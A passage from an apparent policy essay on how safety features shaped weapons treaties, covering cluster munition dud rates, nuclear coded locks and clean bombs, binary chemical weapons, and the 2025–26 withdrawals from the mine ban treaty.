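An inspector can check most of the five conditions by opening one shell, counting and weighing its contents and examining the electronics. To check a failure rate, testers have to fire thousands of bomblets and find every dud. Norway's test found 104 duds among 9,408 M85 bomblets, so the true rate under those conditions could have been anywhere from about 0.9 to 1.3%. Even that test was too small to show whether the M85's failure rate was above or below a 1% limit.

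The dud rate also changes with the conditions. Norway's gunners got 1.11% on average but 1.47% with their largest propellant charge, because faster spin damages the bomblets. A treaty would have needed rules on charges, soil, vegetation, weather and the age of the shells, and governments willing to publish their results. King and colleagues doubted that many would agree to this. They also suspected that allowing the M85 might increase the use of cluster munitions overall. Human Rights Watch had reported from Iraq that the promise of few duds "lulled" British forces into using the M85 with less care.

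Even if everyone had obeyed a limit on the failure rate, it would have allowed many duds. At 1%, the four million submunitions in Lebanon would have left 40,000. Ordinary bombs also fail, as defenders of cluster munitions sometimes pointed out, but one American CBU-87 bomb holds 202 bomblets. Østern calculated in *Basing Policy Responses on Field Realities* that it leaves as many duds as 202 ordinary bombs with the same failure rate. The exception's limit of nine submunitions keeps the number of duds low even if the fuses are poor. If 10% failed, a shell carrying nine would leave fewer than one dud on average, compared with about five for a shell of M85s.

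Limiting the failure rate also does not protect people hit by bomblets that work as intended. Of the 1,063 people recorded as killed or injured by cluster munitions in 2025, 946 were hit during attacks and 117 by remnants, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). Fuses that never failed would have prevented only about a ninth of those casualties. The share will change over time, since duds in Ukraine may injure people for decades, but a limit on duds alone would still have missed much of the harm.

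### The loophole objection

Critics called the exception a loophole, with some justification. According to GICHD, the sensors have only a limited ability to tell a military vehicle from a civilian one. In 2009, GICHD knew of only one war in which anyone had used such weapons. The treaty requires self-destruction and self-deactivation mechanisms but sets no minimum for how often they must work. The exception also favours armies that can afford the weapons, which FFI (2007), Norway's defence research establishment, described as very expensive. African governments had objected to a similar advantage for rich countries when the United States asked for its exception in 1997.

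The reply is that the conditions on number, weight and targeting limit the harm even if the electronics fail more often than expected. Twelve American cluster rockets would leave about 77 duds if 1% of their submunitions failed. If shells carried two submunitions each and 10% of the submunitions failed, an army would have to fire about 385 shells to leave as many. The shells' high price also makes mass use less likely. Norwegian People's Aid, which has cleared submunitions in more than 20 countries, seems to accept this reasoning. Its preface to the 2025 reissue of its own *M85* (2007) lists sensor-fused weapons among the alternatives that governments should buy instead of cluster munitions.

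The exception also differs from the one that Washington sought in Oslo, because a sensor-fused submunition searches for a vehicle for a few seconds and then explodes or should deactivate, rather than staying armed until a victim comes along. The exception is closer to Australia's Oslo proposal to exempt mines that could harm only combatants, although the sensors fell well short of that test.

### The American 1% rule

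The United States stayed out of the treaty and adopted the approach that the Dublin conference had rejected. In July 2008 the Department of Defense announced that after 2018, American forces could not use cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded, with no waivers allowed. According to Human Rights Watch (2017), the policy required the military to remove all but a tiny fraction of its cluster munitions from the active stockpile.

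The rule never took effect. On 30 November 2017, thirteen months before the ban on unreliable types was due to start, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan signed a memo that postponed it indefinitely. The military would keep its existing weapons until it had "enhanced and more reliable munitions" to replace them (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Reversing Course, DoD Will Retain Cluster Munitions*). Commanders could use the old ones in extreme situations to meet immediate needs. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2017) concluded that the new policy had "essentially reversed" the old one.

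Manufacturers had ten years to produce weapons that met the standard, but they did not produce enough. The Pentagon then had to either give up cluster munitions or drop the standard. No treaty bound the Pentagon, so it could drop the standard with one signature.

### The protocol that failed in 2011

The CCW's members, including the United States and Russia, kept negotiating their own rules after 2008. Supporters argued that a weaker protocol could bind the countries with the largest stockpiles, none of which had joined the ban. The final draft, from 2011, would have prohibited cluster munitions made before 1980. Those made later would have needed either a safety feature, such as self-destruction, or a failure rate of no more than 1%, and governments could have taken up to 12 years to comply.

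According to Docherty, campaigners and some signatories of the ban objected to an earlier draft mainly because they feared that a second treaty would weaken the stigma on the weapon and give governments a respectable alternative to joining the ban. In November 2011 about 50 states refused to support the text, and the talks collapsed. Supporters of a ban had stopped a weaker standard by using the same consensus rule that let a few military powers prevent a ban on mines in 1996.

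The countries that rejected the draft did give something up, because it would have outlawed many old American and Russian weapons at once. But it would probably have had little effect on later fighting. The 12-year transition period could not have started before 2012, so a member could still have used post-1980 models without the required safety feature when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. After the transition, members could still have used models with a single safety feature, such as the M85.

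### Ukraine and the return of the 1% claim

In July 2023 the United States decided to send Ukraine artillery shells filled with older bomblets that had no self-destruct fuse. Miller, Copp and Baldor (2023) noted in *White House defends giving cluster bombs to Ukraine* that more than two-thirds of NATO's members had banned the weapon. The Pentagon said that it had chosen shells with a dud rate of no more than 2.35%, and put the rate for Russian weapons at 30 to 40%. Even the American figure was more than twice the Pentagon's own 2008 limit. The true rate was probably higher, because Israel had developed the M85 to improve on these bomblets, and the M85 failed about 10% of the time at the sites in Lebanon. There was still a serious argument for sending the shells, since Ukraine's government wanted them and would have to clear its own land afterwards.

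Lithuania was the first country to leave the treaty, in March 2025, citing the threat from Russia. In its notice of withdrawal, it said that cluster munitions had improved since 2008 and that new safety and self-destruct mechanisms would "minimize humanitarian concerns". Norwegian People's Aid reissued the M85 study that September, largely to answer this claim, and said that no new weapon on the market changed the study's main conclusions. Norwegian People's Aid is not a neutral source, because it has campaigned for the ban, but Lithuania's case would have been stronger with field data from a newer weapon. JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban* reports that 47 countries condemned the withdrawal.

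In the same month, the United States signed a contract with Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company, for a new cluster shell called the XM1208. The contract could be worth up to $829.1 million, according to the Center for International Policy's *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy*. In December 2025 the US Army looked for American factories that could make 30,000 of the shells a year. The Intercept, as quoted by Common Dreams, reports that the shell's designers aimed for a dud rate below 1% by using more complex fuses and self-destruct features. They may have succeeded, since fuses have had nearly two decades to improve. But owners of the M85 also claimed a dud rate below 1%, based on tests, and only a count after a battle showed that the real rate was much higher.

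The treaty has restrained its members much better than outsiders. It had 112 parties in September 2026, and Human Rights Watch (2026) knew of no confirmed use by any of them since 2008. Members have destroyed 179 million submunitions, including many with self-destruct fuses. Russia and Ukraine, which have not joined, have both used cluster munitions in their war, and at least 927 of the casualties recorded in 2025 were in Ukraine.

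## Nuclear and chemical weapons: safety features that protect the owner

A timer on a mine gives some protection to the army that laid it, but most people who find duds are civilians in another country. Many safety features on nuclear and chemical weapons protect the owner more directly. They guard against theft, accidents and leaks while the weapon is stored or on a base, but they don't protect the people its owner attacks.

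If governments adopt safeguards mainly where they would suffer from a failure themselves, they should have needed little outside pressure to adopt features that protect a weapon's owner, and should have been reluctant to adopt features that protect only bystanders.

### Coded locks

By 1960 the United States kept thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe and had assigned some to allied forces. American soldiers were supposed to keep control of these until a war began. Members of Congress who toured NATO bases that December saw American bombs on German aircraft, with German pilots standing by and one young American sentry with a rifle.

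A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm the weapon without the right code, which higher commanders hold and release with the order to fire. The first locks were electromechanical and took a short numeric code. Later ones disable the weapon after a few wrong guesses, so a thief cannot try every combination.

American leaders worried about their own officers as well as their allies. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, Eisenhower recalled late in his presidency that civilians had kept custody of the largest bombs for fear that someone in the military might use them on his own initiative and start a war. OpEdNews' *The U S Nuclear Presence* describes a later review, the Partridge report, which judged the safeguards on weapons under American control adequate. The review recommended steps to stop anyone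 from seizing the weapons assigned to other countries' forces, and noted that coded locks would help.

On 6 June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American units (White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962). His science adviser, Wiesner, had already compared several options, with their costs and completion dates, in *Permissive Action Links* (1962). By March 1963 the programme had the highest national priority (National Security Council, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963).

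No treaty required any of this. The United States had a strong reason to pay for the locks, because a bomb stolen or used without authorisation could have started a war in which the Soviet Union attacked American cities. The locks also made it easier to keep the weapons in Europe, since Congress, alarmed by the lone sentry, might otherwise have pressed to withdraw them.

The armed services worried instead that a lock might jam or a code might not arrive in time. In August 1963 the Pentagon put off a decision on locks for Minuteman, its long-range missiles in American silos, until it had a feasibility study, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). The Navy's submarine missiles went without such locks throughout the Cold War, and Britain's air force armed its bombs with a simple key until it retired them in 1998. The Navy had a reasonable case, because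 submarines are hard to rob and hard to reach by radio. But the government that owns a weapon is made up of people with different interests. The president gained most from the locks, while the services would have had to answer for a weapon that failed to fire.

### One chance in a million

A fission weapon has a core of plutonium or uranium surrounded by ordinary high explosive. To produce a nuclear explosion, the high explosive has to go off at several points almost simultaneously and squeeze the core evenly. In a plane crash or a fire, the explosive will probably go off at one point first, pushing the core unevenly, so the core should fly apart before much of a chain reaction can develop.

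A nuclear weapon is one-point safe if detonating its explosive at one point is sufficiently unlikely to cause a significant nuclear energy release. The American standard, which took its present form in 1968, allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that such a detonation will cause a nuclear energy release greater than that of four pounds (1.8 kilograms) of TNT. Proving this directly would take three million detonations without a failure, by the rule of thumb that applies to tests of mines. Designers therefore rely on calculation, supported by a small number of experiments.

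Some early weapons did not meet the requirement. Between 1958 and 1961, while the United States had suspended nuclear tests, Los Alamos ran hydronuclear experiments. Its scientists detonated weapon assemblies that could sustain almost no chain reaction and released insignificant fission energy, if any. The laboratory's report, *Hydronuclear experiments*, credits this work with identifying one-point safety problems in several weapons. Los Alamos could not make some of the necessary design changes until full testing resumed.

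An accidental nuclear explosion would most likely have happened on an American base or under an American flight path, so here too the owner needed no treaty to act. The one-point standard protects bystanders much less. In January 1966 a B-52 broke up over Palomares in Spain, and the high explosive in two of its hydrogen bombs detonated on impact. Neither bomb produced a nuclear explosion, so both met the standard, but they scattered plutonium over farmland. Two years later, another crash contaminated the sea ice near Thule in Greenland in the same way.

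Laboratories later developed an explosive that is very unlikely to detonate in a crash. Because it is less powerful for its weight, the Navy did not use it in its Trident warheads, which it wanted to keep small and light. That choice left the Navy's own crews and ports at some risk, so owners do not always adopt safety features, even ones that protect them.

### The promise of a clean bomb

Nuclear tests harmed people who had no part in them. In 1954 an American test at Bikini atoll dropped fallout on Marshall Islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. By 1957 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a suspension of tests, but some American scientists argued that more testing would remove the danger.

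Most of a hydrogen bomb's fallout comes from fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium. The fission explosion sets off the fusion of hydrogen, and fusion leaves far less radioactive debris. But designers usually wrapped the fusion fuel in uranium, because the uranium also splits and greatly increases the bomb's power. A "clean" bomb uses lead or another material instead. The Atomic Energy Commission (1957), which built the bombs, announced in May that using large weapons did not have to cause widespread fallout.

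On 24 June 1957 the physicists Ernest Lawrence, Edward Teller and Mark Mills made their case to Eisenhower in a 40-minute meeting. Two days later, according to the historian Gregg Herken's notes to *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, an upbeat Eisenhower told the press to expect a bomb within a few years with "no fallout to injure any civilian or any innocent bystanders".

On 3 July, Eisenhower said that, according to the scientists, the bombs were already 96% clean (*The President's News Conference*, 1957). He offered to let any country measure the fallout from a future test, and said that once the scientists had proved the technology, they would want the Russians to have it too. But according to Herken, Teller had asked an aide outside the Oval Office to tell the president that sharing it was a bad idea. If clean bombs were meant to protect bystanders, Teller's advice would have denied that protection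 to people near the Soviets' own targets, who were mostly Americans and Europeans.

The percentage was also less reassuring than it sounded. If 4% of a 10-megaton bomb's energy came from fission, the bomb would produce as much fission debris as about 27 Hiroshima bombs, and its blast and heat would be undiminished. In a 1955 NATO exercise, umpires simulated 355 nuclear explosions, most of them over West Germany. The estimate of up to 1.7 million German dead did not include deaths from residual radiation. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called it stupid to talk of clean weapons that did a dirty job, according to the White House's *Pre-press conference briefing* (1957).

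Clean bombs also had technical problems. Herbert York, who ran the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard one. The two designs that Herken describes weighed six tons and more than eight tons, far too much for the missiles under development. Even a bomb with no fission would release neutrons that make the surrounding soil, air and water radioactive. Designers considered absorbing the neutrons with boron, but this required a plastic to slow the neutrons first, and the plastic itself produced radioactive carbon. In *Memorandum From Bethe to Killian*, the physicist Hans Bethe told the president's science adviser that reducing the fission share below 1% was of no practical interest, largely because of the radioactivity in the ground.

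Meanwhile, Livermore was designing a light warhead for submarine missiles. It used enriched uranium around the fusion fuel, which was expected to give twice the power for the same weight and much more fallout. The armed forces wanted that warhead. They showed so little interest in clean warheads that in July 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission was discussing how to persuade the Pentagon to ask for more of them. Clean warheads would have protected mainly bystanders, while giving the owner less power for the same weight. This is the clearest support in the nuclear record for the idea that owners put their own safety first when choosing safety features.

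The government did plan a public demonstration. Eisenhower (1958), in *The President's News Conference*, announced in March that United Nations observers would watch a large explosion with reduced fallout that summer. Livermore planned to set off a ten-ton device on a barge, behind shields of lead and borated paraffin that would keep the seawater from becoming radioactive. A bomb dropped on a target would not have had these shields. Eisenhower cancelled the demonstration in July.

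### From a moratorium to zero

As a halt to testing came closer, its opponents suggested limits on fallout instead. A proposal of 30 July 1958, published by the State Department (1958), would have let tests continue within a fallout ration of one megaton a year, which was enough to go on developing battlefield weapons, clean weapons and missile warheads. The proposal warned that without some such limit, public opinion might force the government to stop testing completely. According to *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Dulles*, Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, had suggested to Dulles that the government could announce it would hold future tests only in conditions that assured no fallout.

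Eisenhower chose a moratorium, which began after the United States had conducted 13 tests in the last seven days of October. His science advisers believed that a halt would benefit the United States by preserving its technical lead for a few years. Treaty negotiations with the Soviet Union then broke down over inspections on each other's territory, as *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* recounts. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

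The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground as long as no debris crossed a border. It reduced fallout by moving the explosions, whereas the clean-bomb programme had tried to reduce it by redesigning the bombs. The treaty required little change from the United States, which had held all its tests underground since November 1962 and went on to carry out about 20 a year during the 1970s and 1980s. The treaty protected bystanders very well from fallout and, probably for that reason, removed much of the public pressure against testing itself.

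Safety returned as an argument in the 1990s, when governments began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States proposed to exempt hydronuclear tests of up to four pounds of TNT equivalent, the same figure as in the one-point standard. The Independent's *US backs end to nuclear testing* reports that the Pentagon asked for explosions of up to 500 tonnes, about 275,000 times the proposed limit.

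The US government asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise it on defence, whether the stockpile needed such tests. In *Nuclear Testing*, Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995) reviewed every weapon type that the United States planned to keep. The panel, which included experienced weapon designers, had high confidence in the safety and reliability of the existing weapons. It thought that tests too small to start boosting, the fusion reaction that strengthens a modern fission explosion, would have limited value.

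Eight days after the report, Clinton (1995), in *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*, announced that he would seek a "zero yield" treaty, which would ban any nuclear explosion, however small. If the treaty had allowed small explosions for safety tests, every nuclear power could have conducted them, and outsiders could hardly have told them from small weapons experiments. To protect the American interest, Clinton instead reserved the right to withdraw if officials could no longer certify the safety or reliability of an essential weapon.

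Critics mainly feared that the arsenal would decay. Spring (1995), in *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?*, saw the decision as a major step towards the end of the United States as a nuclear power. A limit of zero is also hard to verify. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* notes that since 2019 the State Department has accused Russia of past experiments that released some nuclear energy. But any low limit would have been hard to verify too, and inspectors would have had to measure an explosion's size as well as detect it. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force.

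### Two chemicals in one shell

Older, unitary chemical weapons contain finished nerve agent and can leak for as long as they exist. In 1969 a leak at an American depot on Okinawa injured 23 soldiers and a civilian. A binary munition keeps two less toxic components apart until use. Depots stored one of the American artillery shell's two canisters separately, and the crew inserted it before firing. The shock of the shot broke the barriers between the canisters, and the chemicals formed sarin in flight. The Bigeye, a 600-pound bomb, mixed its chemicals to form the nerve agent VX after an aircraft released it.

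The United States stopped making chemical weapons in 1969, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to resume production with binary weapons. Hamm (1986) argued in *U.S. Chemical Weapons Are Needed to Deter Moscow's Poison Arsenal* that binary weapons were safer to transport and store, and that the country needed new weapons to deter a Soviet chemical attack. The added safety was a real benefit to the owner, since American soldiers and people living near their depots were the most exposed to a leaking shell.

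The new design's safety benefit was perhaps smaller than supporters suggested, because careful storage and transport could evidently provide much of it. GAO's *The Army's Program To Assure the Security and Safety* (1983) judged the safety programme for the existing weapons "comprehensive and effective", with some gaps in guard training and alarms. The Army later removed its old chemical shells from West Germany safely and on schedule. Special containers made the move safer but more expensive, according to GAO's *Chemical Warfare* (1991).

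The design also had faults. GAO's *Bigeye Bomb* (1989) criticises the Pentagon for testing only once for dangerous pressure inside the bomb, and for treating several failures to produce the agent as "non-tests". The Pentagon later did something similar with landmines, leaving unarmed mines out of its reliability figures. A Department of Defense record shows that Congress twice refused to fund production of the Bigeye and demanded more testing.

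Binary chemical weapons fit the pattern of owner protection less neatly than nuclear locks do. They were safer for the owner but still met years of resistance because they required making new chemical weapons, whereas locks were added to nuclear weapons the United States already had. Opponents objected to new production regardless of the storage risk, and binary shells would have exposed the people under attack to the same sarin. American factories began making the shells in 1987, but in June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop all chemical weapons production and destroy most of their stocks.

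The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its definition covers ingredients as well as finished agents, and expressly includes the key component of a binary system. A canister meant for a binary shell is therefore illegal even if the other component is stored elsewhere. The same chemicals remain lawful in suitable quantities for permitted purposes, so the ban depends on what the owner intends to do with them. An exception for binaries would have let a government store the two halves of a weapon separately and claim that neither was a weapon. The treaty also greatly weakened the storage argument for binaries, because members must destroy their stocks, which leaves nothing to leak.

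## What happened to mines after the ban

The Mine Ban Treaty, like the Chemical Weapons Convention, required its members to destroy their stocks. By late 2025, 94 countries had finished, destroying more than 55 million anti-personnel mines between them, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Only Greece and Ukraine still had stocks past their deadlines of 2008 and 2010 respectively.

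The treaty probably caused most of this destruction. Mines can last more than 50 years in storage, so an army that could keep them legally would have had little reason to pay to dispose of them. Some of the 55 million were no doubt old models that nobody would have used again. But Finland, at least, gave up mines that it is now paying to replace.

The ban also shrank the market. The campaign lists 12 countries as producers, none of them members, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be making or developing anti-personnel mines now. Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) reports that when Finland left the treaty and started looking for mines, it had few foreign suppliers, because most of its partners are still members and cannot make them. The treaty did not cause all of the decline in trade, since the United States, once a large exporter, stopped its exports in 1992, five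 years before the treaty.

### Casualties and clearance

It is harder to tell how many lives the ban has saved, because casualties depend so much on where wars are happening. Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined the ban, accounted for half of the 6,929 casualties recorded worldwide in 2025. A researcher quoted by the Associated Press said that almost two-thirds of Myanmar's townships now had some contamination.

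The casualty total also combines weapons that the treaty affects very differently. In 2024, improvised mines caused 2,077 of the 6,279 recorded casualties, more than any other type. The treaty covers improvised mines that are set off by their victims, but armed groups cannot join the treaty and can make these mines without an arms factory.

Factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 casualties in 2024, triple the number in 2020 and the most since 2011. This count is a better test of a ban on production and stockpiling. Much of the increase probably comes from mines laid by governments outside the treaty, since Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine since February 2022 and Myanmar's army has been using more of them. The low figure for 2020, about 500, may reflect a successful ban, but it may also reflect that few of the countries that still had mines were fighting large wars at the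 time.

Clearance has also reduced casualties, and the treaty helped by giving each affected member a deadline. But the United States, which is not a member, was one of the three largest donors to mine clearance and related work in 2024, so a good deal of this work would presumably have happened without the treaty. Clearance has been slow. Of the 32 members that still have mined land and a deadline for clearing it, 26 have been working on it for at least 20 years.

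In 2024, members released about 1,115 square kilometres of suspect land, 80% of it through non-technical survey. In this kind of survey, teams gather evidence about where mines are without searching the ground for them. Such surveys can return land that villagers avoid only out of fear. Deminers worldwide cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025 and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

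### Members and outsiders

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines found that four of the 31 governments outside the treaty (Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea) used anti-personnel mines between mid-2024 and October 2025. Among the 166 members, there were growing signs that Ukraine was using them, and Thailand accused Cambodia of doing so, which Cambodia denied. So 13% of governments outside the treaty used mines during this period, compared with at most about 1% of members.

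The comparison exaggerates the treaty's effect, because governments that expected to need mines were the least likely to join. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since the campaign's survey began in 1999, and was unlikely to sign a treaty banning them. The treaty's effect is easier to see in a country such as Finland, which joined although it had mines and a long border with Russia, and followed the rules until it left.

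The 1996 safety standards in Amended Protocol II have not done better with these governments. Iran, Myanmar and North Korea have not joined the protocol, although its supporters had argued that standards could bind countries that would never accept a ban. Russia has joined, but its anti-personnel mines have still contaminated large areas of Ukraine and caused hundreds of casualties there. China, India and Pakistan also accepted the standards, and the campaign reported no use by their armed forces in this period. But none of them was fighting a long ground war, so this is weak evidence that the standards restrained them.

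### American policy since 1998

The United States stayed outside the treaty but for many years acted almost as if it had joined. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the country made no new anti-personnel mines, gave none to other countries until 2024, and used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. The ban may have made the mines embarrassing to use. American forces also had little need for them in Iraq and Afghanistan, where they had to keep roads open and their enemies had few vehicles and no large formations to slow down.

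Presidents repeatedly changed the official policy.

| Year | President | Where troops could use anti-personnel mines with timers | Where they could use persistent ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Clinton | Korea only from 2003, except for mines packed with anti-vehicle mines | Korea only |
| 2004 | Bush | Anywhere | Korea only, and nowhere after 2010 |
| 2014 | Obama | Korea only | Nowhere |
| 2020 | Trump | Anywhere | Nowhere |
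| 2022 | Biden | Korea only | Nowhere |
| 2025 | Trump | Anywhere | Nowhere |

Clinton had also planned to join the treaty in 2006 if the military found suitable alternatives, but Bush dropped that goal. Since 2004, each new president has reversed the previous policy on where troops may use mines with timers, but none has brought back persistent mines. The safety requirement lasted longer than the partial ban, probably because nearly all the armed forces' mines already had timers, so they had to change very little.

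The latest change came on 2 December 2025, when Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed a memorandum cancelling Biden's restrictions (Department of War, 2025). Under the interim policy it introduced, American forces may use only mines that are designed to self-destruct within 30 days and have a back-up deactivation feature. These requirements also cover anti-vehicle and hand-laid mines, so the policy is stricter than the 1996 rules.

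In other respects the policy is looser than Biden's. It has no geographic limits, and a regional commander can approve the use of mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances" and notify Hegseth afterwards. It allows the production of new mines if they have both safety features, and the military may destroy old ones only if they no longer work or have become unsafe. The policy does not set a maximum failure rate of its own, but it requires the services to keep checking the reliability of timers and deactivation features in storage, which matters because the batteries are ageing.

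Hegseth also encouraged the services to buy systems that soldiers can switch on remotely when an attack is likely and switch off when the threat has passed. Such a weapon could be active for hours instead of weeks and would endanger far fewer civilians. But if anybody who walks past can set it off while it is on, it would still have the main fault that campaigners see in mines.

The memorandum ordered a review to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days, by 2 March 2026. The interim rules were to apply until Hegseth signed a new policy. Hegseth had already written that he expected the new policy to contain no geographic limits and to leave the decision to commanders, so the review had little room to restore Biden's approach.

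### American mines in Ukraine and Iran

In 2022 the Biden administration promised not to export or transfer anti-personnel mines, but on 20 November 2024 it announced that it would send some to Ukraine, and on 2 December it announced a second delivery. According to Abramson, the administration called the transfers a "limited exception", and it is unclear whether Trump has continued them.

American officials described the mines as non-persistent, but their announcements didn't include types or quantities. The timers made the decision easier to defend. Ukraine would be laying the mines on its own land, where Russia had already scattered large numbers, and mines that went dead within weeks would add relatively little to the danger after the war. But the timers made no legal difference for Ukraine, because members of the Mine Ban Treaty may not acquire anti-personnel mines of any kind.

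In March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, evidence appeared that aircraft had scattered American Gator mines near Shiraz. The mines identified there were anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty does not ban. But Gator bombs normally carry anti-personnel mines too, so some of those may also have landed. Biden's policy would have ruled out such a mixed load in Iran. The interim policy of December 2025 allowed it, because a Gator mine's longest timer setting is 15 days and the policy's limit is 30.

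If anti-personnel mines did fall near Shiraz and were built to specification, they met the American safety standard. People living nearby would still have had to stay away for at least two weeks, and then wait for somebody to remove the duds.

### Five members leave

On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. Two weeks later, Finland's prime minister announced that the country also intended to leave. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Every NATO country except the United States had been a member before these withdrawals, and now six of the 32 are outside the treaty.

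All five governments gave Russia as the reason. The four ministers wrote that military threats to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Paweł Zalewski, Poland's deputy defence minister, said his country had to prepare for increasingly aggressive Russian behaviour, according to Kyiv Post's *Poland Exits Landmine Ban Treaty, Plans to Deploy Mines Along Eastern Border*. UNN quotes the Polish politician Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, who suggested that the only choice was between Russian mines alone and both Russian and Polish mines. This is a fair point about a war on Polish soil, since Russia is not bound by the ban and would probably use mines whatever Poland did, but it does not show that Polish mines would help.

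Military leaders in three of the five countries leaving the ban had recently doubted the need to bring back anti-personnel mines. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, opposed withdrawal. He said that other weapons could achieve the same effect or a stronger one, that mines were ineffective against mechanised infantry, and that watching minefields around the clock would take too many people in peacetime. In December 2024 his Estonian counterpart, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee that Estonia currently had no need to leave the ban. Finland's defence forces had written in June 2022 that they did not regard anti-personnel mines as a critical capability.

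Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was nearly three years old when Merilo spoke, so the invasion alone cannot explain why Estonia changed course three months later. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the Finnish army's inspector of engineers, gave a better explanation. He told the Finnish news agency STT, in a report published by Demokraatti, that the Ukrainians had shared information about types of mine and their effect on the fighting, and that this was one of the reasons Finland was leaving the treaty. Most of Ukraine's experience with mines in the war came after the 2022 assessment. But Finland did not publish the review behind its decision, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the evidence was.

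The UN secretary-general, at least 22 member states, the group of African members and the ICRC expressed deep concern. Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, warned that the global consensus against mines was "starting to fracture" and called the idea of a safe mine a fallacy. Twenty-one prominent people, including Lloyd Axworthy, who had started the Ottawa process, appealed to the five governments to reconsider.

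The treaty's members were more restrained when they met in December 2025. Their final report expressed "regret" over the withdrawals and called them a setback, and some delegations acknowledged the departing countries' security concerns. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the wording was too weak. Amnesty International's *The ghost of a century past. Anti-personnel mines are back in Europe* criticises the European Union, which had supported the treaty for decades, for refusing to condemn the withdrawals. The EU was in an awkward position because all five departing countries are EU members. They had also left the treaty lawfully, after giving six months' notice.

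### The mines they want

Finland, a democracy that left the ban, has decided to start with mines simpler than those with timers. That choice might be surprising if safety features were as important as the United States argued in 1997. Finland's defence forces want to buy a million anti-personnel mines from Finnish companies for about €100 million, and hope that production will begin in 2028. One type is a tube with a tripwire that soldiers can fix to a tree, and the other explodes when somebody steps on it. Mikkonen said Finland had mines like these before it gave them up in 2012. Most of the old mines followed a design from the 1960s.

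StratPost's *Finland Plans Landmines After Ottawa-Ban Exit* reports that Finland's defence forces would consider sensors, remote control and automatic neutralisation only later. So the first million mines will presumably be persistent. Mikkonen wants them to be simple, affordable and easy to use, according to Euromaidan Press' *Helsinki plans domestic landmine manufacturing*.

This choice makes military sense. Finland is preparing for a war that may never come, so it needs mines that can sit in a depot for decades and that factories can make quickly in an emergency. Electronic timers need batteries, which deteriorate in storage. A minefield that destroys itself within 30 days is also a poor barrier against an attack that could come at any time, because soldiers would have to keep replacing it.

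Finland plans to rely on its soldiers rather than the mine's design to protect civilians. They will not lay live mines in peacetime, and their training covers marking, recording and monitoring minefields and choosing sites that reduce the danger to civilians. Mikkonen said that after a war, "we know where the mines are" and can clear them. Finland's army is better organised than most armies that left unmarked minefields in the twentieth century, so this promise deserves some trust. But armies have rarely followed their own rules on marking, and none can look after a minefield once the enemy has captured it. Finland itself had accidents with anti-personnel mines, mostly in Lapland after the Second World War.

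Amended Protocol II still binds all five countries, so Finnish troops will normally have to fence and monitor any persistent mines they lay. Finland's interim solution may be an exception. Finland is training with directed fragmentation charges it already owns. These were lawful under the ban as long as a soldier fired them, but a tripwire turns them into mines. The protocol lets troops leave some mines of this kind unfenced for up to 72 hours.

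Poland's plans are larger and less clear. The state-owned company Belma has made about 100,000 mines a year and expected to be able to make up to 1.2 million in 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine. It plans to produce 5 to 6 million in all, but this figure includes anti-vehicle mines, which the ban never covered. UNN reports that the armed forces are also looking for "new generation" mines, including systems that lay them by drone. Anti-personnel mines dropped from drones would count as scatterable, so the protocol would require both safety features.

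Lithuania also intends to make mines. Officials told Reuters in 2025 that Lithuania and Finland would supply themselves and Ukraine, according to Counter-IED Report's *Finland and Lithuania set to produce anti-personnel mines*. Finland has since become more cautious. Mikkonen said in October 2026 that selling mines to Ukraine would need special legal and political approval, and that Ukraine was mainly a source of expertise.

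In public, the governments justified leaving mainly by citing Russia and military need. Lithuania's case for leaving the cluster munitions treaty, by contrast, relied partly on improved safety mechanisms. Overton (2026), of the charity Action on Armed Violence, argues in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* that the purchase threatens to reverse decades of humanitarian progress. A million mines is nearly nine times the number that deminers destroyed worldwide in 2025. The mines will not harm civilians while they are in storage, so their effect depends on whether Finland has to fight and how well its soldiers keep minefield records.

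### Ukraine and the rule against leaving in wartime

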